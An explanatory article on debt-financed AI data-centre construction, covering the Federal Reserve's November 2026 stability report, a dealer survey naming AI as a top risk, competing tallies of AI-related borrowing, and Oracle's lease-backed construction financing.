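# Borrowing to build AI data centres and the Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability warning

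## What the Federal Reserve reported, and who named AI the top risk

An AI data centre is a large building full of specialised chips, where companies train AI models and run them for customers. Building one takes a lot of money long before it brings in revenue. Until 2026, the largest technology companies could pay for much of this from their own cash flow. To keep building at the same pace, they now borrow heavily from bond investors, banks, life insurers and lending funds.

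On 13 November 2026 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, published the autumn edition of its Financial Stability Report, a twice-yearly review of weaknesses that could turn a shock into a financial crisis. Unlike other recent editions, it had a section on data-centre debt. It also included the results of a small survey in which 20 of 23 finance professionals named AI as a leading risk. The survey made the headlines, but the Fed's own judgement was much calmer than the headlines were.

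### What the report is for

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (May 2026) defines a financial system as stable when banks, other lenders and markets can keep supplying households and businesses with the money they need, even after something bad happens. That definition explains why these reports contain so little forecasting. Fed staff distinguish shocks, which are the bad events themselves, from vulnerabilities, which are features of the financial system that would make those events worse. Most of the report is about vulnerabilities because shocks are hard to predict, while staff can measure vulnerabilities as they build up over months or years.

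Nobody can predict when the profits of AI companies might suddenly fall, but the Fed can check today how high share prices are relative to earnings and how much hedge funds (lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and the wealthy) have borrowed to buy shares. These two conditions largely determine whether a fall in profits would hurt only shareholders or everybody else too.

The vulnerabilities fall into four groups. The first is asset valuations, because prices that are high relative to earnings, rents or their own history have further to fall. The second is borrowing by businesses and households. When their income drops, those with heavy debts cut spending, and their lenders lose money too. The third is leverage inside the financial sector. A bank or fund that has borrowed a lot cannot absorb large losses, so it stops lending, sells assets or shuts down. The fourth is funding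 risk, which arises when investors can withdraw their money quickly. Many institutions promise to return investors' cash at short notice but invest it in assets that take a long time to sell. If enough investors ask for their money at once, the institution has to sell assets at fire-sale prices, which lowers the value of similar assets at other institutions.

Debt for data centres belongs mainly under business borrowing. But a fund that borrows to lend to a data-centre developer also adds to leverage in the financial sector, and to funding risk if its investors can ask for their money back.

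The Fed uses the review's assessment to help set the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra cushion of shareholders' money that large banks must hold when the danger of unusual losses is high. The Fed also acknowledges that some risks are too new or too hard to quantify for its framework to capture. The newer ways of paying for data centres could plausibly be among them.

### Bonds, spreads, leverage and the other terms

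A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. The company that issues it gets the money now, pays interest on a schedule and repays the full sum on a fixed date. Rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P Global grade the risk that the company will default, or fail to pay what it owes. Debt they judge to have a fairly low risk of default is called investment-grade. Lower-rated debt is called high-yield because investors want more interest for holding it. At the end of 2025, by the Federal Reserve's count, investors held about $8.3 trillion of investment-grade corporate bonds and $1.8 trillion of high-yield and unrated ones, so a company with a good rating can borrow from a much larger market.

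The spread is the extra interest that a borrower pays over a government bond of the same maturity. If the US government borrows for ten years at 4% and a company borrows at 5%, the company's spread is one percentage point. Investors ask for it mainly because the company might default. The autumn edition of the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) put spreads on triple-B bonds (the lowest rung of investment grade) about 0.7 percentage points below their historical median in October 2025, and high-yield spreads about 1.6 points below theirs. A year later both were still below their long-run medians, though high-yield spreads had widened slightly, according to *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026), a close summary of the November 2026 edition for the Chinese business news service Yicai. A narrow spread can mean that companies are in good health, or that investors no longer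 ask for much compensation for risk. The second possibility is why the Fed discusses spreads under asset valuations.

Leverage is the share of an asset's or company's funding that is borrowed. If a data centre costs $1 billion and its owners borrow $800 million of that, leverage is 80%. If the data centre then loses 10% of its value, the owners lose half of their $200 million stake. If it loses 25%, the owners have nothing left and the lenders are $50 million short. For banks and hedge funds, the Fed usually measures leverage as assets divided by the owners' money, which would be five to one for this data centre before any losses.

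Some of the lending is private credit, which means loans made by investment funds and insurers, outside banks and public bond markets, on terms that outsiders often cannot see. One such lender is the business development company, a US investment fund that lends to mid-sized firms and sells its own shares to the public. A special-purpose vehicle is a separate legal entity set up to own one project and borrow against it. If the project fails, the lenders have a claim on the project, and the company behind it owes only what it has promised separately, for instance as a tenant or guarantor. Those promises make the total debt of the data-centre boom hard to calculate.

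A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Oracle. Advanced-computing debt is the Fed's category for borrowing that pays for AI data centres, chips and related infrastructure.

### Twenty people out of 23

International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) was one of the headlines that followed the November report. It ends with the words "Fed Survey", so a hurried reader could easily mistake the survey's finding for the Fed's own.

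Before each edition of the Federal Reserve's stability report, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of the Fed's twelve regional banks, survey a couple of dozen people who work at broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients and for themselves), banks, investment funds and advisory firms. In the two previous rounds, staff asked which shocks over the next 12 to 18 months, "if realized", would do the most harm to the functioning of the US financial system, according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, a chapter of the May 2026 edition. According to the chapter, readers should not take the answers as the opinion of the Fed's Board or the New York Fed. The same disclaimer applied in November, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

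Because of the words "if realized", a respondent who names AI is saying that an AI shock would hurt badly if it came, and may still think it unlikely. The question also covers only the US financial system. The headline's "wider global economy" probably comes from the Fed's own caption, which in the May edition described the answers as risks to the US financial system "and the broader global economy".

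Respondents mentioned AI most often, but 樊 reported that they saw cyberattacks and problems with government debt sustainability as the risks with the most severe potential consequences. The same split had appeared in the spring, when few respondents listed a cyberattack among their top risks but those who did considered it the most damaging.

The percentages are easier to judge as people.

| Survey round | People asked | Most cited risk | Named AI |
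|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 23 | Policy uncertainty, 61% (14 people) | 30% (7 people) |
| Spring 2026 | 20 | Geopolitical risks, 75% (15 people) | 50% (10 people) |
| Autumn 2026 | 23 | AI, 87% (20 people) | 87% (20 people) |

The share of respondents naming AI rose from 9% in the spring of 2025, or about two people in a group of this size, to 87% in the autumn of 2026. The second most common answer in the autumn 2026 round was a broad correction in risk assets (shares and other investments that can lose value quickly), which 52%, or 12 people, named. *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, in the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報), lists the remaining risks as higher long-term interest rates at 48%, and cyberattacks and the sustainability of government debt at 43% each.

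With only 23 respondents, one person changing their mind moves the result by more than four percentage points, so the gap between 48% and 43% is too small to be meaningful. The rise in AI mentions, from 10 in 20 respondents to 20 in 23, is much larger. If both groups had been drawn at random from the whole profession, a rise that large would happen by chance only about one time in fifty. But the respondents were not drawn at random. They are contacts of the New York Fed who work for firms that trade and lend in the markets they are judging, so they are well informed but not entirely disinterested.

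A better reason for caution is that the top answer changes quickly. The survey records current worries among finance professionals well, but it doesn't reliably predict what will go wrong. No contact named an oil shock in the autumn of 2025, yet 70% did six months later, after the Iran conflict broke out. investingLive's *The Fed's twice yearly Financial Stability Report highlights* reports that the sustainability of US government debt led the list in the autumn of 2024, while inflation had fallen from first to fifth since the previous round. Policy uncertainty, geopolitics and AI have each topped the list since then.

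Still, 87% is high even for a survey whose answers follow the news. Policy uncertainty led an earlier round with 61%, and geopolitics led another with 75% during a war. AI has also risen in each of the last three rounds, which does not look like a response to a single event.

### What the respondents meant by AI

Concern about AI covers several different fears, and the mix has changed over time. In the autumn of 2025 the fear was about share prices. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2025), a news item from the American Bankers Association's magazine, listed sentiment toward AI as a new concern, and the Federal Reserve said asset prices could fall sharply if that sentiment turned. An investor who buys an overpriced share with cash can lose that money, but no lender loses with them.

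Respondents first raised debt as a concern in the spring 2026 round. They told New York Fed staff that companies were increasingly borrowing to invest, "creating leverage in the system", in the words of the Federal Reserve's summary. They also still worried about share prices, and some worried that AI would weaken the labour market.

By the autumn, respondents listed more concerns. They mentioned high share valuations, cyberattacks that use AI, and the complicated forms of financing around AI, according to 樊. EconoTimes also lists uncertain returns on very large capital spending and the risk of a correction in AI-related shares. 信報 reports that respondents also feared slower profit growth in the industry could set off a general fall in the market.

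Only the worry about complicated financing is directly about debt, and the worry about cyberattacks is unrelated to financing. Uncertain returns are closely tied to debt, because a company that borrows to build a data centre owes the interest whether or not it finds customers. High share prices matter to lenders less directly. If a company's shares collapse, it finds it harder to raise money from shareholders and may then struggle to refinance its loans.

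At most 87% of respondents, therefore, were worried about data-centre debt, and the true number could be well below 20 people. The 87% may also leave out some respondents who were worried about AI, since a person who listed a correction in risk assets may have had AI shares in mind, as several respondents in the spring said they did.

### The Fed's own verdict

The new section is titled "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout". *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, an article in the business magazine Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026), reports that none of the five previous editions, going back to 2024, had a similar section. The closest was a discussion of AI and algorithmic trading in November 2025. In the new section, Fed staff counted more than $680 billion of new advanced-computing debt by October 2026. They found that seven large technology companies also had over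 $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that accounting rules do not yet treat as debt. They put the exposure of the largest US bank groups to the companies and vehicles involved at close to $1 trillion.

The Fed did not change its overall grades, even though the number of respondents naming AI rose from seven to 20 between the autumn of 2025 and the autumn of 2026. In November 2025 and May 2026, it called asset valuations elevated, vulnerabilities from business and household debt moderate, financial-sector leverage notable and funding risks moderate. The November 2026 edition reached much the same result in all four groups, according to 樊's summary. The banking system remained "sound and resilient", in the phrase EconoTimes quotes.

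Both results can be right, because the grade for borrowing covers every business and household in the country, and much of it reflects household finances. Household debt has fallen below its historical median relative to the size of the economy, most borrowers have good credit records, and most homeowners have a large stake in their homes. Business debt has also been shrinking relative to the economy, but it is still in the top quarter of its historical range. Within that total, advanced-computing debt is growing very fast while other borrowing grows slowly, so the fast growth will not show in the average for some time. Most of the new debt also comes from technology companies with investment-grade ratings, which would worry lenders least.

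The grade is also incomplete, because debt ratios leave out commitments such as a lease on a building still under construction or a guarantee that nobody has yet called on. 樊 describes a shift in this direction, away from ordinary corporate bonds and towards private loans, project finance and rapidly growing promises by large companies on behalf of others. "Moderate" is a fair description of what the ratios measure, but they capture only part of the data-centre boom.

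Fed staff seem more worried about data centres in their written discussion than in the grade they gave. According to 信報, they described complex links between the companies building data centres, public credit markets, private lenders and special-purpose vehicles, and called the result a vulnerability that needs close monitoring. They saw both a benefit and a risk in circular financing, in which a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees its own customers. Rich companies that back weaker ones could absorb losses in a downturn and so limit the harm to the rest of the financial system, but they could also be far more exposed than their balance sheets suggest.

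The Fed's account of possible shocks also changed. In May, when half the contacts had already named AI as a risk, the Fed described three near-term risks, and AI came up only as a tool for attackers. The three were cyberattacks, a long conflict in the Middle East and higher long-term interest rates. In November, staff described how AI could cause a financial shock. Investment in AI had been an important source of US growth during the year, and if profits disappointed, share prices could fall, credit could tighten and companies could cut investment, which would slow the economy further. High leverage in parts of the financial sector would make all of this worse, and hedge fund leverage was at its highest since the data begin in 2013. The Fed's framework is meant to separate a hypothetical shock like this from the borrowing that would amplify it, which staff can already measure.

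Two Fed officials continued to discuss the subject on 16 November, after the report was published, though neither said that a crisis was coming. Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's Board, said in a speech in Milan that opaque financing can make a sell-off worse, because investors who cannot tell where the risk lies tend to flee from everything that might contain it. Lichtenberg reported that Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, said Board staff had begun to model AI scenarios ranging from a growth boom to a disappointment.

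The report generally reflects information available on 28 October 2026, but its figures for the seven technology companies run only to the end of the second quarter. The 23 respondents answered in September and October. On 12 November, the day before publication, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips and one of the seven companies whose commitments the Fed had added up. The responses and the data predate his resignation.

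## Bonds sold by the largest technology companies

The biggest borrowers in the data-centre boom are among the most profitable companies in the world, and for most of their history they had little need to borrow. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (an institution that serves central banks), shows that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had for years carried much less debt relative to their assets than other US companies outside finance.

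### Why rich companies started to borrow

Operating cash flow is the money a business takes in from customers minus its running costs. Capital expenditure is what it spends on things that last, such as buildings and chips. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, and the company can use it for dividends, share buybacks, takeovers or savings.

Aldasoro and colleagues found that by 2025 the free cash flow of the five companies had fallen below their capital expenditure. Free cash flow is what remains after a company has paid for its data centres, so the finding means that building now absorbs more than half of the cash these businesses generate. It doesn't mean they are short of money. For example, a company that generates $100 billion in cash and spends $55 billion on building has free cash flow of $45 billion, which is less than it spent but is still left over.

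If the same company's operating cash flow rises by 15% a year and its capital expenditure by 50%, the $45 billion surplus shrinks to about $32 billion after one year and $8 billion after two. In the third year the company is $34 billion short. These growth rates are only illustrative, but they show how a company with plenty of cash can need to borrow within three years, even while its operating cash flow is growing. At the five real companies, capital expenditure was rising as a share of revenue, and some already had shrinking free cash flow by the end of 2025.

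The Fed dates the shift to heavier borrowing to 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

A company that runs short of cash could sell new shares instead of borrowing. Aldasoro and colleagues give several reasons why the largest technology companies mostly don't. AI share prices swing a lot, large share sales are practical only during short periods, and new shares leave existing owners with a smaller part of any future profit. Lenders are owed only interest and repayment, so if the data centres turn out to be very profitable, the shareholders keep everything above that.

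### What the Fed counted

By October 2026, borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of advanced-computing debt that year, by the Fed's count, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Average monthly issuance rose more than sixfold, from about $11 billion to about $68 billion. Most reports describe the rise as fivefold, which compares about ten months of 2026 with all of 2023.

At that pace, the 2026 total would be a little over $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026), an article on a speech by the Fed's vice chair for supervision, gives the same estimate for AI-linked borrowing that year.

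Advanced-computing debt rose from less than 6% of the investment-grade debt issued by nonfinancial companies in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. These figures exclude banks and other financial firms, which borrow routinely as part of their business. An investor who buys a proportional share of every new nonfinancial bond would now lend almost a third of that money to AI infrastructure, without deliberately favouring it.

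The Fed estimated the public debt outstanding in October at more than $1.1 trillion. If borrowers have repaid little of what they issued this year, about 60% of that debt is less than a year old.

A separate Fed figure covers all the debt on the balance sheets of Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Published accounts disagree on when this debt passes $800 billion. EconoTimes, in its article on bank exposure, says it did so by the end of June 2026, but Lichtenberg quotes Michael Barr of the Fed's Board as saying on 16 November that it "is expected to exceed $800 billion before year's end". Barr's version deserves more weight because it is a direct quotation from an official citing the report, and an official would be unlikely to describe a level passed in June as something to expect by December. The amounts are close either way, but if the debt had passed $800 billion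 by June, it will end the year well above that level, because the companies have kept borrowing.

Adding this $800 billion to the $1.1 trillion would count many bonds twice. The $800 billion also includes old bonds that the seven companies sold for other purposes, such as takeovers. The $1.1 trillion leaves those out, at least in principle, but includes debt from developers and other borrowers outside the seven.

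### Why other counts differ

AI debt is hard to count because a company such as Amazon can spend the cash from a bond on chips, warehouses or anything else, and may not know in advance how much will go to each. Some analysts count the whole bond as AI debt, some count part of it, and others count only bonds tied to a particular data centre. They also have to choose which borrowers, kinds of debt and countries to include.

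Published totals for 2026 range from $228 billion to $680 billion. 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives a worldwide total of $599 billion for the year to date but doesn't say who compiled it. 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026), another Chinese news report, gives a total of $489 billion for the technology giants and summarises a Goldman Sachs estimate. The Bank of England counts only the hyperscalers' AI-related bonds.

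| Who counted | Amount | Borrowers included | Debt included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Over $680 billion by October | Borrowers that finance advanced computing | Public deals and Rule 144A securities |
| Unnamed compiler, in 金融界 | $599 billion by 29 November | AI-related borrowers worldwide | Bonds, leveraged loans and private debt |
| Goldman Sachs, in 中财网 | $489 billion by July | AI-related borrowers, with hyperscalers about 40% | AI-related debt of all kinds |
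| Bank of England | Over $305 billion | Hyperscalers | AI-related bonds |
| Unnamed compilers, in EconoTimes | $228 billion to $296 billion | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | Bonds |

The Fed's row covers ordinary public bonds and securities sold under Rule 144A, a US rule that lets a borrower sell to large institutions without registering the securities for sale to the public. Those institutions can then trade them with each other. The Fed left out private placements under Section 4(a)(2), in which a borrower sells directly to a few investors who mostly keep what they buy. Much private credit works in a similar way, so the Fed's total excludes some of the debt that is hardest to see.

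Of the two largest totals, the Fed's is $80 billion higher, even though the Fed excluded some private debt and stopped counting a month earlier, while the other total includes private debt. The most likely explanation is that the Fed defines advanced computing more broadly, for example by counting the whole of a technology company's bond where the other compiler counts only part. Neither total includes everything in the other, so subtracting one from the other does not give the amount of private debt.

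Aldasoro and colleagues give a rough idea of what is missing, estimating that private credit funds had more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related companies at the time of their bulletin, up from almost nothing. But they used a data provider's categories for AI, big data and cloud technology, which must include many software companies that have never built a data centre. According to a summary by 中财网, Goldman Sachs put private-market deals for data centres at close to $200 billion since the start of 2025. The two figures are similar partly by coincidence, because the first covers outstanding loans to a wide group of companies and the second covers deals made over a period for data centres alone.

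Estimates of the hyperscalers' own bonds agree much more closely. Forty percent of Goldman's July total is about $196 billion, the five-company range in EconoTimes is somewhat higher, and the Bank of England's figure is higher still. These could easily be estimates of the same growing total made at different times of year. Compared with the broader totals, they suggest that hyperscalers issue between two fifths and half of AI debt themselves. Chipmakers, data-centre developers, neoclouds and special-purpose vehicles issue the rest.

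The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' AI-related bonds at about 8% of investment-grade issuance, while the Fed puts advanced-computing debt at about 31%. These percentages are shares of different totals. The Bank of England's 8% amounts to $305 billion, which implies a market of about $3.8 trillion. The Fed's 31% implies a market of at most about $2.2 trillion, even if all $680 billion of the debt it counts was investment-grade. The Bank of England is probably dividing by a wider market that includes bonds issued by banks, and it also counts fewer borrowers. The Fed's share is the better guide for someone who lends to ordinary US companies, and the Bank of England's is better for someone who buys investment-grade bonds of every kind.

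A third comparison is with the US government's own borrowing. *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports JPMorgan analysts' finding that AI companies' debt this year equalled 68% of the Treasury's new long-term borrowing. Insurers and pension funds need long-term bonds to match payments they have promised decades ahead, and they can buy them from either kind of borrower. The ratio measures how strongly the two compete for that money. It is a poor measure of the amount of AI debt, because it would also rise if the Treasury shifted to shorter-term borrowing.

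### Selling the bonds, in dollars and euros

Amazon had sold about $53 billion of bonds in 2026 by July, compared with about $25 billion for Oracle and $20 billion for Alphabet, according to 中财网. By these rough totals, Amazon accounted for more than a quarter of the bonds all hyperscalers had issued that year.

A company that sells this much debt usually splits it into several bonds with different repayment dates to suit different investors. A money manager may want to be repaid in three years, for example, and a life insurer in thirty. The company's banks announce a provisional spread for each bond and collect orders, often within a single day. The banks cut the spread if investors order several times the amount on offer, but if there are too few orders, the company has to pay more or sell less.

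Repeated sales gradually reduce this demand. A fund that already owns a lot of Amazon bonds takes a bigger risk on one company with each purchase, and many funds have rules that limit how much they can lend to a single borrower. Funds therefore want a higher spread to buy more, even if Amazon's business is as healthy as before. Christine Lagarde (2026), the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote in a letter of 6 November to two members of the European Parliament that large-scale issuance had raised the hyperscalers' own borrowing costs in both dollars and euros.

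Hyperscalers can reach investors who don't yet own their bonds by borrowing outside the United States, and their first big wave of foreign borrowing was in euros. The ECB estimated that they had about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding, close to 10% of all the bonds they had issued. In 2026 Amazon and Alphabet became the largest issuers of euro bonds among nonfinancial companies, including European ones.

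This happened quickly. According to the same ECB analysis, US technology giants account for just under 10% of the new euro bonds that nonfinancial companies sell, but only slightly more than 1% of the benchmark indices of euro corporate bonds, which track the existing stock. If they kept up that share of new bonds, their weight in the indices would slowly rise towards 10% as older bonds matured. Funds that copy an index would then have to buy more of these companies' debt, whatever the funds' managers thought of AI.

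European politicians worry that this borrowing could raise their governments' borrowing costs. Lagarde found little sign of that so far. ECB staff detected only small and temporary effects on the timing and price of similar corporate bonds, and no significant effect on government bond yields. Euro area investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly while adding to their holdings of government debt. She was less sure about the years ahead, when she expects AI borrowing to grow substantially and come from a broader range of companies.

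### What spreads and default insurance can reveal

Investment-grade spreads hardly changed between the spring and 28 October 2026, according to 樊's summary of the Fed's report. This is consistent with Lagarde's finding that the hyperscalers were paying more, because the average across thousands of bonds from hundreds of companies can stay flat while spreads rise for a handful of heavy borrowers.

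Even if a company's spread is steady, its interest rate rises when government bond yields do, and those yields rose considerably in 2026. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) attributes the rise in long-term yields to higher inflation and growing concern about public finances, and notes that major central banks were tightening policy. If the yield on a ten-year government bond rises from 4% to 4.75% and a company's spread stays at 0.8 percentage points, the company's rate rises from 4.8% to 5.55%.

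Investors often judge how worried lenders are about a company by looking at credit default swaps, which are contracts that work like insurance on the company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. Suppose a fund insures $10 million of bonds at a premium of 0.5%, or $50,000 a year. If the company defaults and the bonds are then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller pays the fund $6 million.

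That premium gives a rough estimate of the chance of default. A seller who charges 0.5% a year and expects to lose 60% of the insured amount in a default breaks even if the company has about a 0.8% chance of defaulting each year (0.5% ÷ 60%). The seller's own estimate is usually lower, because sellers also want to be paid for taking the risk.

Swap premiums often move before bond prices do, since traders can buy protection without owning the bond or finding someone to lend it to them. But premiums can overstate the risk of default. A bank that has lent heavily to data centres with the same tenant may be unable to sell those loans, so it buys swaps on the tenant to reduce its exposure. These purchases raise the premium even if nobody at the bank thinks a default is likely. When a company borrows on this scale, part of any increase in its premium therefore reflects how much lenders have already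 lent.

The Fed's figures on spreads end before the sell-off in AI shares in November 2026, but the amount companies borrowed during the sell-off is some evidence of what came next. By 29 November, AI-related borrowers had issued $80 billion of debt that month, according to 金融界, and only June was higher, at $115 billion. Companies tend to postpone bond sales when credit investors are worried, so a fall in issuance is one of the first signs of trouble, and issuance did not fall in November. The total does not show what interest rates the borrowers had to pay, however, and since most of the year's issuance came from investment-grade companies, weaker borrowers could have had a much harder month.

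Lenders can stay calm while shareholders panic, because shareholders take losses first. Suppose a company has $100 billion of debt and its shares are worth $2 trillion. If the shares lost half their value, there would still be $1 trillion of equity to absorb further losses before lenders lost anything. Narrow spreads on such a company's bonds show that lenders expect it to survive, but they are very little evidence of whether its data centres will make money.

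Aldasoro and colleagues found a more troubling version of this gap among the smaller companies that borrow from private credit funds. AI-related companies paid an average of 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate on these loans, compared with 6.1 for other companies. Lenders therefore treated loans to AI companies as about as risky as other loans, while shareholders valued AI companies as if they would make extraordinary profits. The researchers concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating future cash flows.

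A third possibility is that both prices are about right. A young company might have a one in ten chance of becoming enormous and a fairly ordinary chance of going bust. Its shares would be expensive because it might grow that much, but its loans would be priced like anyone else's, because lenders don't share in the gains and its risk of failure is ordinary. The comparison does show that, at the end of 2025, lenders were not charging extra to lend to a new industry, even though they were lending to it much faster than before.

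### How far the borrowers' strength goes

There are good reasons not to worry much about the hyperscalers' bonds. Most of the advanced-computing debt comes from companies with investment-grade ratings. These companies started with little debt, earn large profits from older businesses such as advertising and online retail, and could cut their building plans if funding became scarce. Many heavily indebted companies get into trouble because they have to find new lenders during a bad year, but a company that has sold long-dated bonds doesn't have to do this.

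The interest is manageable too. At an assumed rate of 5%, Amazon would pay about $2.7 billion a year on its $53 billion of new bonds. One extra percentage point on the $680 billion of borrowing the Fed counted in 2026 would cost all the borrowers together only about $7 billion a year. Higher spreads alone would probably not stop the hyperscalers from building.

Lenders also had some warning of the scale of borrowing. In June, Morgan Stanley predicted that AI-related debt issuance worldwide would exceed $570 billion in 2026, according to Austin Globe's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*. The $599 billion counted by late November is about 5% above that figure.

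The speed of the borrowing weakens several of these points. Aldasoro and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", but their data ended in 2025. AI-related borrowers issued $226 billion of debt in all of 2025, according to 金融界. They issued more than two and a half times as much in the first eleven months of 2026. At the monthly pace reported by the Fed, and ignoring repayments, the $1.1 trillion outstanding would double in about sixteen months. Starting with little debt does protect companies, but that protection shrinks as they borrow more, and the data behind the reassurances are always several months old.

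Aldasoro and colleagues point out that long-term debt can match the long life of a data centre. This is true of the building, but by the rule of thumb they cite, the building is only a quarter of the cost. The other three quarters goes on computers and related equipment, which wear out or become obsolete much sooner. A company that buys chips with a thirty-year bond will probably replace them several times before it repays the bond. It avoids having to refinance the original debt in a bad year, but it has to pay for each replacement out of cash flow or by borrowing again.

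Hyperscalers can stop ordering new buildings fairly quickly, but they can't so easily get out of leases and supply contracts they have already signed. These commitments have grown faster than the companies' debt, Lichtenberg reports. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' total potential exposure, including these commitments, at just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes. Ordinary debt is a small part of that sum.

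A default by Amazon or Alphabet remains unlikely. The hyperscalers' bonds are the safest part of the debt funding AI data centres, and an investor who owns only those bonds would lose money only if several things went badly wrong. Companies with weaker finances issue much of the remaining debt, and many of them could borrow only because a hyperscaler had promised to pay them rent.

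## Oracle's leases and the construction loans that rest on them

A data-centre developer is a property company that builds data centres and rents them out. Few could borrow billions of dollars on their own credit for a building that has no income yet. A signed lease from a hyperscaler makes such borrowing possible, because lenders then look mainly at whether the tenant will pay the rent.

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) writes in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Columbia Business School paper, that AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating as of March and could not have supported large construction loans on their own. They got their computing through hyperscalers, whose good credit in effect supported the loans.

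In several such chains, an AI company pays Oracle for computing, Oracle pays rent to a developer, and the developer pays its lenders. Oracle has less cash and a lower credit rating than its big cloud rivals, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on Oracle's latest results.

### How a lease becomes a loan

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the cost of a campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building costs $2.2 billion, the power connection $0.4 billion and the computers $5.6 billion. The tenant usually pays for most of the computers, so the developer has to fund about $2.6 billion.

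Before construction starts, the tenant signs a lease promising to pay rent for a fixed number of years from the day the building is ready. The developer takes this lease to lenders, along with its permits, electricity plan and contract with a builder. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that developers typically borrow 70% to 80% of the cost. At 75%, the loan for this campus would be $1.95 billion, and the developer and its investors would put in the other $650 million.

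Lenders usually pay out a construction loan in stages as the work advances. The developer collects no rent during this time, so the interest is generally added to the debt or paid from a reserve. Once the tenant accepts the finished building, it starts paying rent, which the developer uses to pay the lenders.

Suppose the rent is $260 million a year for fifteen years, the tenant also covers electricity and upkeep, and the loan's interest rate is 6.5%. Repaying the loan over the life of the lease takes about $207 million a year. That leaves the owners about $53 million a year, so the rent could fall by a fifth before they missed a loan payment.

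This works well only if the lease lasts as long as the loan. US data-centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but hyperscalers now want shorter ones with options to renew, according to Lichtenberg's article on a Moody's study, *Moody’s flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (2026). AI equipment lasts only four to six years, and the companies don't know what kind of building they will want after that. If the lease in the example ran for five years, the developer would still owe about $1.5 billion when it ended. Lenders therefore often also want a residual value guarantee, in which the tenant promises to make up the shortfall if it leaves and the building is worth less than an agreed amount.

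### Replacing the construction loan

Most bank construction loans last only a few years. Once the building is finished and rent is coming in, the riskiest period is over, and the developer can look for longer-term, cheaper debt to repay the banks.

One way is a project bond. The company that owns the data centre sells long-term bonds to investors such as life insurers and pays them from the rent. The other is securitisation, which means selling claims on pooled rents. The developer moves several finished data centres into a special-purpose vehicle, which sells securities in layers that differ in who gets paid first.

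Say the pool collects $100 million a year in rent. Senior investors have first claim to $60 million, junior investors to the next $20 million, and the owners keep the rest. If rents fall to $75 million, the senior investors still get their full $60 million, the junior investors get $15 million and the owners get nothing. The senior investors lose money only if rents fall by more than 40%, so they accept a low interest rate.

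Pooling loans reduces risk most when the tenants are unlikely to fail together, as when ten buildings are rented to ten healthy companies in different industries. If Oracle rents all ten, the pool is closer to one big loan to Oracle.

Securitisation is still the smaller part of the market. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that between 2025 and 2028 the buildout will need outside debt of about $800 billion from private credit, $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from structured finance, which includes securitisation. The corporate bond figure is out of date, since the five largest hyperscalers have sold more than that in 2026 alone.

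Refinancing can also fall short even when the building is fine. If long-term lenders want 8.5% instead of 6.5%, the same $207 million a year supports a loan of only $1.72 billion. The developer then has to find about $230 million elsewhere or ask the banks for more time. Rates could rise that much if government bond yields rose or investors lost confidence in the tenant.

### Oracle's finances

Oracle built its business on database software, which large companies pay for year after year. In the quarter to 31 August 2026, its software revenue fell by 3%, while revenue from renting out computing infrastructure rose by 121% to $7.4 billion (Oracle, 2026). Its debts and commitments have also grown quickly. Most of the figures below come from EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026).

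| Measure | Oracle's figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and other borrowings | $125.3 billion | 31 August 2026 |
| Uncommenced leases | $288 billion | 31 August 2026 |
| Free cash flow | −$5.4 billion | Quarter to 31 August 2026 |
| Contracted future revenue | $664 billion | 31 August 2026 |
| S&P credit rating | BBB-, the lowest investment grade | July 2026 |
| Five-year credit default swap | 2.95% a year | 19 October 2026 |

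An uncommenced lease is a signed lease that has not started, usually because the building is unfinished. Oracle's uncommenced leases rose from $100 billion to $248 billion in one quarter in the autumn of 2025, according to *Oracle Lease Commits*, a note from the credit research firm CreditSights. The firm expected those leases to start by the middle of 2028.

If the $288 billion of rent is spread over fifteen years, it comes to about $19 billion a year once every lease has started. Interest on Oracle's borrowings, at an assumed 5%, is a little over $6 billion a year. The leases will therefore probably use far more of Oracle's cash flow than its bonds do.

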